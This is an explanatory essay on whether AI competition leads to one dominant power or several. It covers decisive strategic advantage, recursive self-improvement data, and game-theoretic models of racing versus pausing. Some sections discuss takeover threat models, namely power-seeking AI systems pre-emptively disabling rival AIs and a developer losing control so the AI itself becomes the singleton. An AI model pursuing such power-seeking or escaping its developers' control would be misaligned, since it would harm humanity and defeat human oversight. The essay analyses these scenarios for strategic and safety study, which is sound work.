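# How AI developers' expectations of one another shape the choice between one dominant power and many

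## What are a singleton and a multipolar outcome, and what does it mean to anticipate a rival?

A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and China, are trying to build artificial intelligence that outperforms people at nearly every mental task. A developer that expects its competitors to push ahead has a reason to do the same, but it may be able to wait if it expects them to wait. Governments, which can fund or restrict these projects, make similar guesses about one another. These guesses may affect who holds power as well as market share. Some researchers think whoever builds the technology first could end up in charge of everyone else, while others expect power to stay divided. Writers on the subject call a world with one power at the top a singleton and a world with several a multipolar outcome.

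### One agency at the top

A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom took the term from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member, and defined it in *What is a Singleton?* (2005). This agency must be able to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to effectively control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were close enough to interfere with it.

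The definition does not specify what form the agency takes. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a superintelligent machine (one far more capable than any human mind) that nobody could thwart. Bostrom also includes cases with no ruler. If every advanced culture came to hold fundamentally the same values, the cultures and their shared values would form an "agency" in his broad sense. A moral code whose followers treat one another better than outsiders might also spread to everyone. Once enough people follow it and can check on one another well enough, the remaining outsiders do better by joining. Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also lists democracy, tyranny, a dominant AI and a set of global norms with effective means of enforcement as possible forms.

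A singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents with their own aims, as a liberal democracy does, so it may look nothing like an empire. If a machine were in charge, it might stay almost invisible, enforcing a few background conditions such as security. World government is only one type of singleton. According to Bostrom, all types can solve global coordination problems, in which everyone would gain if all acted together but nobody can bring that about alone. The first example he lists is dangerous arms races.

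A singleton is not necessarily desirable. With good enough surveillance, a bad one might last forever, because it would face none of the outside pressures on a badly run state today, such as competition from neighbors, emigration, and better ideas from abroad. Bostrom nevertheless thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. His historical argument is that political organization has grown in scale from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. This trend is weak support for any claim about AI, since it doesn't indicate when a singleton would form and fits a slow merger of states as well as a sudden takeover.

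### Several powers

In a multipolar outcome, several powers shape the future and none can overrule the rest. *Superintelligence 17*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, describes it as an outcome in which no single agent takes over the world. According to the notes, this may happen naturally or because somebody arranges it for safety. The term covers both powers that trade under a treaty they all keep and powers that spend a century with missiles pointed at one another.

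With a singleton, nearly everything depends on what the agency at the top wants. Forecasting a world with several powers also requires working out how they will deal with each other, and good intentions on every side do not guarantee a good result.

Writers differ on how stable a multipolar outcome has to be. In the multipolar scenario of *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023), AI systems stop improving before any of them gains a commanding lead, perhaps because states have signed treaties, but a later shift in power could still produce a singleton. The essay *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* instead treats multipolarity as stable, one possible end of an unstable transition that might otherwise end with a single dominant nation or in existential catastrophe. The second, stricter usage is more helpful here. If five laboratories compete today, the result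 is still open, and calling their competition a multipolar outcome would assume that none of them will come to dominate.

### Decisive strategic advantage

A contest ends in outright victory when one side gains what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage. *Scenarios and branch points* quotes his 2014 definition: "the level of technological and other advantages sufficient to enable complete world domination". The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction, because the holder may also have to be safe from every attack its opponents could mount, now or later. The required level also changes over time, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve little against modern armies.

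*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* tightens the definition further by requiring the holder to have an effective countermeasure to every possible move by its opponents. A country with the world's best missiles would therefore still lack the advantage if a single hostile submarine could survive its attack and fire back with nuclear weapons.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning of people who think AI could let one actor become a singleton. They expect AI systems to eventually do most of the work of AI research. Progress would then depend on how good the best existing system is at research, so the leader's systems would improve faster than anyone else's, and even a small lead would widen without further luck. The leader would next apply this research capacity to military technology, such as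 coordinated swarms of drones, defenses against nuclear missiles, and cyberattacks that could disable a rival's means of retaliation. On this view, it could eventually neutralize its opponents with little or no loss to itself and shut down their AI programs for good. Critics dispute these steps, and whether a real front-runner could complete them all is an empirical question.

Having the advantage is also different from using it. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. Whether that amounted to a decisive strategic advantage is arguable, but the American government did not use its monopoly to disarm the Soviet Union by force. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* considers it implausible that, with AI, several groups would hold such an advantage at different times without using it to entrench themselves. The atomic case is only weak evidence against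 this, because forcing the Soviet Union to disarm might have required a nuclear war, and a government that could disarm its rivals without killing anyone would be much more tempted to do so.

### How many powers, and by what route

Either conquest or a bargain can lead to one dominant power or to several, though people tend to associate one power with conquest and several with a bargain.

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* describes the familiar case of a single power emerging through victory, in which a state with nuclear weapons secretly reaches superintelligence first and becomes the hegemon. A single power can also emerge through agreement. In the Baruch Plan of 1946, the United States proposed handing its atomic monopoly to an international agency, with no Security Council veto to shield countries that broke the rules. If the plan had passed and held, the agency would have controlled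 the most destructive weapon in existence without fighting for it, and would have been a singleton in at least that one field. The Soviet Union rejected the plan.

Victory can also leave several powers. The Allies defeated Germany and Japan in 1945, and within a few years the United States and the Soviet Union faced each other with nuclear weapons, neither able to dictate to the other. Several powers can also remain by agreement, as with the treaties in *Scenarios and branch points*, where states that recognize the danger of self-improving machines, or of a hegemon, stop development before anyone can dominate.

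Some proposals are harder to classify. In the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail* of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence will confer a decisive economic and military advantage and that democracies have to get there first. In a passage that Amadori and colleagues quote, he has the United States first make sure of winning and then offer China and other adversaries a deal in which they accept limits on the spread of the technology, and the United States shares the technology's peaceful benefits and stays out of their internal affairs. Several states would formally survive, but whether the outcome was really multipolar would depend on who could overrule whom if the agreement broke down. If the United States could enforce the deal against everyone else and nobody could enforce it against the United States, the result would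 be very close to Bostrom's singleton.

How a singleton forms matters to the people who will live under it. Bostrom warns that trying to create one by force while opponents still have significant power has its own drawbacks and risks. He also thinks a singleton created before anyone has won could share the benefits more fairly than one a winner sets up for itself. A government might therefore accept a common authority it helped design, but still fight hard to stop a rival from becoming that authority.

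### The players

Companies make most of the everyday decisions about how fast to develop AI. Amadori and colleagues describe a marked increase in efforts explicitly aimed at superintelligence, including those of the start-up Safe Superintelligence Inc. and the established firms Meta and Alibaba. They also quote a pitch deck in which Anthropic predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. This prediction gives investors who believe it, and competitors who read it, a reason to fund faster development.

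States can finance a project, restrict it, take it over or attack someone else's. Their rivalries do not always match those of the companies. An American laboratory may worry most about another American laboratory, while officials in Washington worry about China. The laboratory is then in two contests at once, and a decision that makes sense in one may be a mistake in the other.

AI systems can act for others, for example by advising a government or negotiating for a firm, and they might also come to act for themselves. Amadori and colleagues point out that people who expect the first developer to dominate usually assume its operators will be able to control a superintelligence. People who expect human extinction reject that assumption. If they are right, a company could build superintelligence first and then lose control of it, leaving the AI as the singleton. Even if its AI stays obedient,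 a state that wins the race might not remain internally stable, and Bostrom's definition of a singleton requires safety from internal threats as well as foreign ones.

### Best replies and two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. For example, two developers might each choose whether to race (develop at full speed) or hold back. A developer's best reply is the choice that serves it best, given what it expects the other to do. In an equilibrium, each developer's choice is a best reply to the other's, so neither gains by changing course alone, even if the result is bad for both.

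In a prisoner's dilemma, each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does. Racing wins the lead if the rival holds back and avoids falling behind if the rival races. Both therefore race, although both would prefer mutual restraint. Expectations hardly matter, because even a developer certain that its rival would hold back would still race. Better information or warmer relations will not help unless they change what the developers stand to gain or lose.

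The assurance game differs only in that a developer would rather hold back if its rival does. It may fear, for instance, that a system built in a hurry would escape its control, and so prefer slower progress alongside a competitor to a lead won by racing. If the rival races, the developer's best response is still to race. The game therefore has two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race, and the outcome depends on what each side expects the other to do. The traditional illustration is a group of hunters who can catch a stag only if everyone stays at his post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, and each will stay only if he is confident that the others will.

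Which of the two games AI developers are in depends on how they weigh the benefits of leading against the dangers of rushing. Two rivals may weigh these differently, and we need numbers to work out how confident a developer must be before restraint is the better choice.

### Guessing what the other side guesses

To anticipate a rival, developer A starts by predicting what developer B will do. But B is making its choice in the same way, so A cannot predict B very well without some idea of what B expects A to do. B's expectation depends in turn on what B thinks A expects B to do, and so on, with no natural stopping point.

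Aschenbrenner's proposed deal depends at every step on this second level, beliefs about beliefs. The American lead has to become clear enough for China to conclude that it cannot win. The United States has to predict when China will reach that conclusion and time its offer accordingly, before China grows desperate and tries sabotage or a military strike. If Chinese leaders thought they could still catch up, or doubted that a victorious America would keep its word, the American lead might provoke the attack that the offer was meant to prevent.

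Mistaken beliefs can bring about what they predict. Suppose developers A and B are in an assurance game, so each would hold back if the other did, but each wrongly believes the other is determined to win no matter what. Both race to avoid being left behind, and each takes the other's racing as confirmation of its belief. The prediction about behavior has come true, but the belief about motives is still false. Racing won't correct that belief, because from the outside, a developer bent on winning looks much like one afraid of losing. Bank runs work the same way. Depositors who wrongly think a sound bank is about to fail all withdraw their money, and the bank fails.

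Rivals can also misjudge each other's beliefs while judging each other's preferences correctly. A and B may each know that the other would prefer to hold back. But if A thinks B sees A as committed to racing, A will expect B to race in self-defense and will race in response. B, reasoning the same way, will race too. Beliefs about decisive strategic advantage can go wrong in the same way. A government that doubts AI could ever give anyone control of the world may still prepare for sabotage, because it thinks its rival believes such control is possible and fears that someone else will get it first.

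Knowing that a rival means well is therefore not always enough. A also needs to know that B knows A means well, and B needs the same assurance about A. Game theorists call a fact common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. A statement both sides hear in the same room comes much closer to common knowledge than the same statement given to each in private, because a private message leaves each side guessing what the other has heard.

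## Could the first developer to build superintelligent AI dominate all others?

Nobody knows whether the first superintelligent AI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. Developers have to decide how fast to move before anyone can find out, so their beliefs about what the winner would gain drive the race, even if false.

Suppose racing would raise a company's chance of finishing first from 40% to 60%, at a cost equivalent to $50 billion in money and added danger. If finishing first is worth $200 billion, the extra chance is worth $40 billion, and the company does better to hold back. Now suppose its directors see a 10% chance that the winner will take everything, a prize they value at $2 trillion. The expected prize rises to $380 billion and the extra chance is worth $76 billion, so they race, even though they think it 90% likely that no such prize exists. A greater danger of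 losing control of the AI could still outweigh the larger prize. If the 10% chance is illusory, the directors won't find out during the race, because the only real test comes when somebody builds superintelligent AI.

### How a small lead could grow

The usual argument for dominance begins with AI that improves AI. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design even better machines, and that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an explosion isn't automatic, because new ideas may get harder to find as the easy ones run out. For progress to accelerate without extra people or chips, a 1% improvement in AI algorithms has to raise the rate of further improvement by more than 1%.

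A similar condition determines what happens to a lead. Suppose two developers start at capability levels 1 and 0.8, a ratio of 1.25. If both grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio stays at 1.25. If each improves at a rate equal to the square of its level, a developer twice as advanced improves four times as fast, and the ratio grows without limit. If feedback is weaker than exponential growth requires, such as a rate equal to the square root of the level, the ratio shrinks toward 1.

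| Rate of growth | Time | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square root of the level | 10 | 36 | 34.7 | 1.04 |
| The level itself (exponential) | 1 | 2.7 | 2.2 | 1.25 |
| Square of the level | 0.9 | 10 | 2.9 | 3.5 |
| Square of the level | 0.99 | 100 | 3.8 | 26 |

In the squared case, a developer that starts at level x reaches level 1/(1/x − t) at time t. The leader's level would become infinite at time 1, so the equation must stop holding before then, when chips, electricity or ideas run short. Most of the leader's advantage appears just before time 1, so the size of that advantage depends heavily on when the equation stops holding.

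However, the follower always reaches each level exactly 0.25 time units after the leader, with level 10 at time 1.15 and level 100 at time 1.24. A delay of a few months might therefore be harmless while progress is steady but disastrous if progress is accelerating sharply.

Money can also widen a lead. Better models bring in revenue that pays for more chips and data, which make the next models better. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop clearly already operates within individual AI firms.

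### A contest between attack and defense

Even a brief lead might be enough for a developer to dominate if it could use that lead to disable everyone else. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein examine this possibility in their draft paper *The polarity problem* and ask how likely a single winner is, given that at least one power-seeking artificial general intelligence exists. In their model, the competitors are AI systems pursuing their own goals, but much of the reasoning would also apply to a state or company with an obedient AI.

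The first such system has a reason to disable potential rivals before they can interfere with its plans. The next one will expect this and prepare a defense. In the simplest version of the model, an attack permanently disempowers a target that has not completed its defense and fails against one that has. The leader therefore wins if its attack takes less time than the follower's lag and defense combined:

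attack time < lag time + defense time

Each system also has to go through a "takeoff" period of development before it can attack or defend. The model gives both systems the same takeoff time, so its length doesn't affect which one wins. A follower that can build defenses exactly as fast as the leader can build attacks will still lose, because it starts later.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give two numerical examples. In one, the lag averages 60 days, the attack 6 days and the defense 3 days, with a little random variation in each, and a single winner is practically certain. In the other, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 days and the defense 3 days, and the chance of a single winner is about 0.3%.

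Someone who cannot estimate the durations may still be able to rank them. The leader is sure to win if either the lag or the defense time alone is longer than the attack time. In another example, a person gives a 70% chance that the lag is longest and the defense time shortest, and 22% to the other rankings in which the leader must win. That person should put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. These numbers illustrate the method and are not forecasts.

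The two philosophers use cybersecurity to argue that attack may be faster than defense. If an attacker and a defender each have the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, they will probably find different flaws, and the attack will succeed. A defender with enough resources to find and fix nearly all its flaws would be safe, so heavy spending may favor defense. Superintelligent AI might greatly reduce the resources needed to find flaws, but nobody knows which side would benefit more.

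The next version of the model lets the leader decide whether to attack. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, peaceful coexistence at 60 and a failed attack at 0. It will attack only if it thinks its chance of success is above 60%. If it values a failed attack at 50 instead, the threshold falls to 20%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein conclude that a leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty, such as retaliation or the loss of trade, and that a follower will almost always defend.

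When either side may attack, the follower's prospects are poor. Its attack works only if its lag and attack time together are shorter than the leader's defense time, and the leader may strike while the follower is still undefended. Because of this danger, a system that doesn't know whether it is ahead is more likely to defend than attack. Additional rivals also discourage an attack, because a leader that wants sole control has to beat all of them. With a 90% chance against each of five rivals, and independent results, it would have only a 59% chance of beating all five. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore favor variety among AI systems, so that one method of attack is less likely to work on everyone.

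Bostrom expected the shape of the takeoff to matter as well. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein quote an example in which a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a "crossover point" and then three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its nearest competitor reached the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein reply that the shape of the takeoff makes no difference in their model, because only the timing of attack and defense matters.

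That reply assumes that a completed defense always holds, however strong the attacker has become. The paper mentions an alternative from the economics of conflict, in which each side's chance of winning can equal its share of the total resources used. If the levels in the growth example stood for those resources, the leader's chance would be 56% at the start, 78% at time 0.9 and 96% at time 0.99. Bostrom would then be right about the takeoff. This alternative is probably closer to the truth, because strength as well as timing usually matters in real conflicts.

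The model also assumes that the systems cannot avoid conflict by bargaining. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that a follower gains nothing from concessions if the leader can still profit by attacking afterward. They accept that large gains from trade might give the leader a reason to keep its word, which would favor a world with several powers.

The philosophers would tentatively welcome such a world. If each new AI system has a 10% chance of sharing human values, a single winner has a 90% chance of being hostile or indifferent, whereas about a tenth of a large population would be on humanity's side. This argument holds only if the chances are fairly independent. Developers who train their systems in similar ways might all make the same mistake, leaving no friendly systems. Even a friendly tenth might be unable to protect people from a long war among the others, a danger the philosophers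 acknowledge.

### What could let followers keep up

In practice, followers also learn from the leader, though the argument so far has assumed that they reach each level by their own efforts. Researchers change jobs and publish papers, and a competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers. Just learning that an approach works saves others from trying the alternatives. Theft could remove the lag altogether, since a copied model is as capable as the original. The thief would still need chips to run it and know-how to improve it.

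The leading companies were close together in the spring of 2026. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives scores from the Arena leaderboard, on which people vote for the better of two models' answers. In March, Anthropic had 1,503 points, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481, while the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek had 1,449 and 1,424. Under the usual formula for such ratings, voters would prefer Anthropic's model to DeepSeek's only about 61% of the time.

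The best closed model led the best open-weight model, which anyone can download, by 3.3% in March 2026, up from 0.5% in August 2024. Imitation had thus kept followers close to the leaders, but they had not caught up. However, votes on everyday answers are a poor measure of how well a model does AI research, and the leaderboard leaves out unreleased models. A developer could be increasing its lead internally while its public products remained close to everyone else's.

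Physical limits could also slow the leader. Cunningham and colleagues list shortages of human judgment, data, and chips for experiments and training as possible bottlenecks. Progress may also stall because AI helps with only part of the work. If training a model involves two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI nearly eliminates the computing power needed for one, the total falls by only about half. Further progress then depends on the other process. Some better algorithms also help only when run on more training chips, so a developer with excellent software but too few chips could lose its lead to one with more hardware.

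Scarcity can also change the result of an attack. In an example from Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, the leader needs 100 days to attack, while the follower is 51 days behind and needs 50 days to prepare its defense, so the leader wins by a day. If scarce resources make both attack and defense take 50% longer but leave the lag unchanged, the attack takes 150 days and the follower is ready after 126.

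Anthropic thinks limits such as energy or chip shortages are unlikely to stop progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that the company has seen no flattening so far. This is some evidence against an imminent limit, but growth can look exponential until shortly before a bottleneck slows it. Opposition may also come from outside the industry. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that American developers had canceled $85 billion of data center projects in three years.

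Even if AI progress did accelerate, the gains might be too narrow for one developer to dominate its rivals. AI learns most easily where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. It could therefore get much better at improving algorithms without getting equally good at running factories or finding submarines. The developer would need those broader abilities too, though its narrow system might discover a way to acquire them.

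Finally, followers can cooperate. If two competitors each had 30% of the world's AI chips, they could pool them and have more than a leader with 40%. They could also cut off the leader's supplies or, in the extreme case, attack it. But a coalition has to form in time, and its members have to trust one another not to use the shared work to become the next leader.

### Whether AI research is already feeding on itself

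In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its research and development its Claude models do. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of this work in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. For more than 90% of the work, Claude either led or did large parts under close direction, but it was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

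*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes the method. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, sorted them into categories and had Claude investigate how much AI contributed to each. A separate Claude model then assigned the ratings. The rise from February is too large to be a rounding error, but Claude is not an independent judge of Anthropic's progress.

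The share of tasks AI leads is also a poor guide to how much faster the work gets done. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that Anthropic's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) spent around 80% of their session time waiting for human input. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* explains that human review of code had also become a bottleneck. If people still have to do a fifth of the work at their old pace, the whole process can become at most five times faster, even if AI does the rest instantly.

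In a newer study, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, worked with Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026, to measure directly how fast Anthropic's models were improving. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* reports METR's estimate that the models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed about 80% of the speedup to the use of AI in research and development, and found that growth in computing power did not explain it. It warned that the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow.

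This is fairly good evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, but it doesn't show that the process sustains itself. Progress could double in speed once and then continue at the new pace. Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the feedback is strong enough to keep raising the pace. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, and worked out how much each extra point would have to help researchers for that to happen.

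They assumed that 1% more research effort eventually yields about 1% more algorithmic efficiency, because both have roughly tripled every year. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index, so each point must raise research effort by at least 15% (1 divided by 0.065) for the loop to sustain itself. Anthropic's models gained 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8, and its engineers reported that using Claude made them four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, a fourfold gain is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Reaching the threshold would have required roughly a tenfold gain.

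The economists think the fourfold figure is itself very likely too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* gives a low-confidence guess that Anthropic's labor sped up by a factor of about 1.55, which would be less than 3% per point. But the threshold may also be lower. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, while one estimate they list is tenfold. With the rest of the formula unchanged, the tenfold estimate lowers the threshold to about 7%, so 9% would be enough. They also believe that each point now helps researchers more than it used to, which an average over 16 points would hide. The feedback loop probably did not sustain itself over that period, but the estimate is too rough to show how close it came.

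When AI speeds up one company's research, the company's lead widens only if its rivals' research doesn't speed up as much. If Anthropic made 1.9 years of progress in a year, measured at the old pace, while a competitor made one year of progress, a lead of six months' progress would grow to nearly 17 months. If AI sped up the competitor's research equally, the lead would stay at six months. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months, so Anthropic is not the only developer using AI this way.

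### How to recognize a lead that grows on its own

In the squared-growth example, the leader pulls away even though the follower's lag in time is always 0.25, so counting how many months followers are behind would not be enough. It would be stronger evidence if a developer's progress kept speeding up while its staff and computing power stayed the same. The gap in capability would also have to widen over several generations of models, including unreleased ones, and in practical work as well as easily checked tasks. If competitors still fell further behind after adopting the leader's published methods, imitation would no longer be enough to keep the field close.

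A single impressive model is weaker evidence. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an essay about Claude Mythos Preview, argues that Anthropic made about half a year's normal progress in two months. That could be the start of a faster trend or a one-time jump, and only results from later models can show which.

Better data would help. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI labor, and suggest randomized trials to measure how much a more capable model raises researchers' productivity. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose tracking several measures, including the share of research spending that goes to capital. As CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes, outsiders currently depend almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies, and even with better indicators an intelligence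 explosion might be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

Companies have a competitive reason to keep such information private. METR's published report leaves out most of the evidence METR considered most useful for supporting its conclusions. Anthropic removed it, saying that the details could help other AI developers. Those developers therefore cannot check this evidence before deciding how to respond to the claim that Anthropic is moving nearly twice as fast.

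## When does expecting a rival to race make racing the best reply?

A developer that cannot check how fast its rival is moving has to act on a guess. Pausing makes sense only if the developer is sure enough that its rival will hold back too. How sure it must be depends on what it could win by racing alone and lose by pausing alone. A small game with invented numbers makes the relationship exact.

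### A game with numbers

Developers A and B each decide whether to race or pause, without seeing the other's decision. The table gives A's payoffs, and B's mirror them.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3 | 0 |
| **A races** | w | 1 |

Each developer gets 3 if both pause but only 1 if both race, because a mutual race adds danger and leaves neither clearly ahead. If only one races, it gets w, the value of pulling ahead, and the one that pauses gets 0.

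Let p be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will pause. If A pauses, it gets 3 with probability p and 0 otherwise, or 3p on average. If A races, it averages wp + (1 − p). Pausing is therefore the best reply when

3p > wp + (1 − p)

For any w below 4, this is the same as p > 1/(4 − w).

| Value of racing alone (w) | Confidence A needs that B will pause |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 2.5 | 67% |
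| 2.9 | 91% |
| 3 or more | No level is enough |

At w = 3, a developer that is certain its rival will hold back gets 3 whether it races or holds back too. Above 3, it does better by racing, so the assurance game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, even though a mutual race is no more attractive than before and neither developer has become more hostile.

A 10% chance of total domination can be enough here too. If racing alone is worth 2 in an ordinary contest but 12 when the winner can dominate everyone, w is 3 (0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 12).

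The worse defeat would be, the more confident A must be that its rival will pause before pausing itself. If pausing alone is worth −1 instead of 0, the confidence A needs at w = 2.5 rises from 67% to 80%. A still worse defeat pushes the figure closer to 100% but never all the way, so two developers that are sure enough of each other can still pause. A more dangerous mutual race lowers the confidence needed. If a mutual race is worth 0.5 instead of 1, and pausing alone is worth 0 again, A needs only 50%.

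### Why racing can be the safer bet

At w = 2.5, both developers prefer pausing together to any other outcome. But if A has no idea what B will do and treats pausing and racing as equally likely, pausing gives A an average payoff of 1.5 and racing gives 1.75. Racing has the higher average because A loses 1 if it pauses while B races, but only 0.5 if it races while B pauses.

Game theorists call mutual racing the risk-dominant equilibrium in this case. In a symmetric game with two choices, this means that racing does better than pausing against a rival equally likely to do either. Racing becomes risk-dominant once w passes 2. When w is between 2 and 3, two developers who both want a pause may therefore still race, simply because neither knows enough about the other.

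In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described how this kind of caution can reinforce itself, which he called the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. A homeowner comes downstairs with a gun and finds an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly. But the homeowner may shoot because he fears the burglar is about to, and the burglar has the same reason to shoot first. Each also knows that the other has this reason, which gives him a further reason to shoot.

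Something similar can happen among AI developers even if few of them are set on winning. Suppose developers differ in how much they value being the only one to race. They all know how common each type of developer is, but not which type their rival is.

| Share of developers | Value of racing alone (w) | Confidence needed to pause |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | No level is enough |
| 20% | 2.8 | 83% |
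| 20% | 2.5 | 67% |
| 40% | 2 | 50% |

The first 20% of developers will race whatever happens, so nobody can be more than 80% confident that a rival will pause. Developers who need 83% confidence to pause will therefore race too, which lowers the maximum confidence to 60%. Those who need 67% then race, which lowers it to 40%, so the last group, which needs 50%, also races. Everyone races, although four-fifths of the developers would have preferred a mutual pause.

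If only 10% valued racing alone at 4, and the other 10% valued it at 2.8, confidence that a rival will pause could be as high as 90%, and everyone except the committed racers could pause. A modest change in how many developers seem determined to win can therefore change what all the others do.

### The case for racing

People who favor racing usually think that the prize is very large and that the rival is unlikely to hold back. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, reconstruct this view before arguing against it. They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that is at least as good as the most competent people at every mental task. The case for racing assumes that someone can build AGI soon, that controlling it gives a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's safety and prosperity depend on who gets that advantage, and that some other power is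 racing or soon will be.

In 2024 Aschenbrenner argued forcefully against waiting for a treaty. He reasoned that a government that understands AI well enough to fear it will also understand that falling a few months behind could mean staying behind forever. Under any treaty, each side would be tempted to break out and reach superintelligence first, and each would fear that the other was about to. He therefore thought any arms control arrangement would be "extremely unstable", at least around the arrival of superintelligence. He also pointed to the poor record of treaties on climate change, which he considered a much easier problem.

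In 2026, the writer Hunter Ash contrasted AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build, leave unused and fire only if attacked. If superintelligence is as dangerous as its critics believe, Ash argues, making it and using it are the same act. A country that has held back then has nothing to retaliate with, so a rival that secretly builds superintelligence and keeps control of it wins. Ash concludes that mutual restraint cannot work unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%.

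Some advocates also doubt that delay would improve safety much. According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, they argue that researchers need more capable systems to study, and may need them to do part of the safety research. Delay would also postpone cures for diseases and other benefits. Sarah Kreps, in an essay for Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), argues that faster AGI development could make the strategic balance between the powers more stable.

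Racing is the best reply if a rival cannot be trusted to pause, defeat is permanent, and caution adds little safety. People disagree about whether these conditions hold.

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, quotes both Aschenbrenner and Ash and disputes Ash's 50% figure. In its model, nothing happens if neither side builds superintelligence. If one side builds it, that side either keeps control and wins or loses control and ruins everyone. Ash's figure is correct if ruin is exactly as bad as victory is good. If ruin is nine times as bad, racing against a paused rival is worse than pausing when the chance of losing control is above 10%, which makes the game an assurance game.

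The essay points out that this 10% stays the same however bad it would be to lose the race. But the badness of losing does affect how confident each side must be that the other will pause before pausing is its own better choice. Suppose the chance of losing control is 10% and ruin is 20 times as bad as victory is good. If defeat is as bad as victory is good, each side has to be at least 45% confident that the other will pause. If defeat is three times as bad, the figure is 62%. Ash's fear of a secret project is therefore a strong argument for making a pause verifiable, but it doesn't show that a pause would be against either side's interest.

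Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also reply to the claim that speed helps safety research. If AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to learn from each generation of systems. Much safety research tests systems for danger, which does little good if competition prevents a developer from stopping after a bad result. And well-behaved AI would not by itself stop a government from misusing it or a frightened rival from starting a war. Grace (2026) likewise argues in *AI as a Trojan horse race* that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish developer.

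### Does a shared disaster deter anyone?

A shared disaster is an AI catastrophe that ruins every actor, whoever caused it. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, found that the prospect of a bad enough shared disaster can make a mutual pause stable. The economist David Tan found that it makes no difference to whether actors race. The two results come from different assumptions about what the rival will do.

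In Abraham and colleagues' simplest model, two countries choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives A and the other receives B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of developing AGI. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c.

Accelerating against a cautious rival therefore gains a country (0.5 − x)(A − B) but also brings the shared loss, c. With A at 100, B at 20 and x at 0.3, the gain is 16. If c is below 16, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma, and if it is above 16, they are in an assurance game. In the assurance game, the confidence each country needs that the other will be cautious is 16/c, which is 80% if the shared loss is 20 but only 16% if it is 100.

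Root's (2026) *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* begins with a bleaker game between the United States and China. Mutual cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but the dominant equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might make possible, repeated dealings between the two countries, and the option of a preemptive strike, each of which makes the rivalry worse. Conditions for cooperation, in the form of support for nonproliferation, can appear only when the model includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate over time. Abraham and colleagues differ from Root on repeated dealings, which can help sustain restraint in their model, but in both analyses a large enough danger can change the game.

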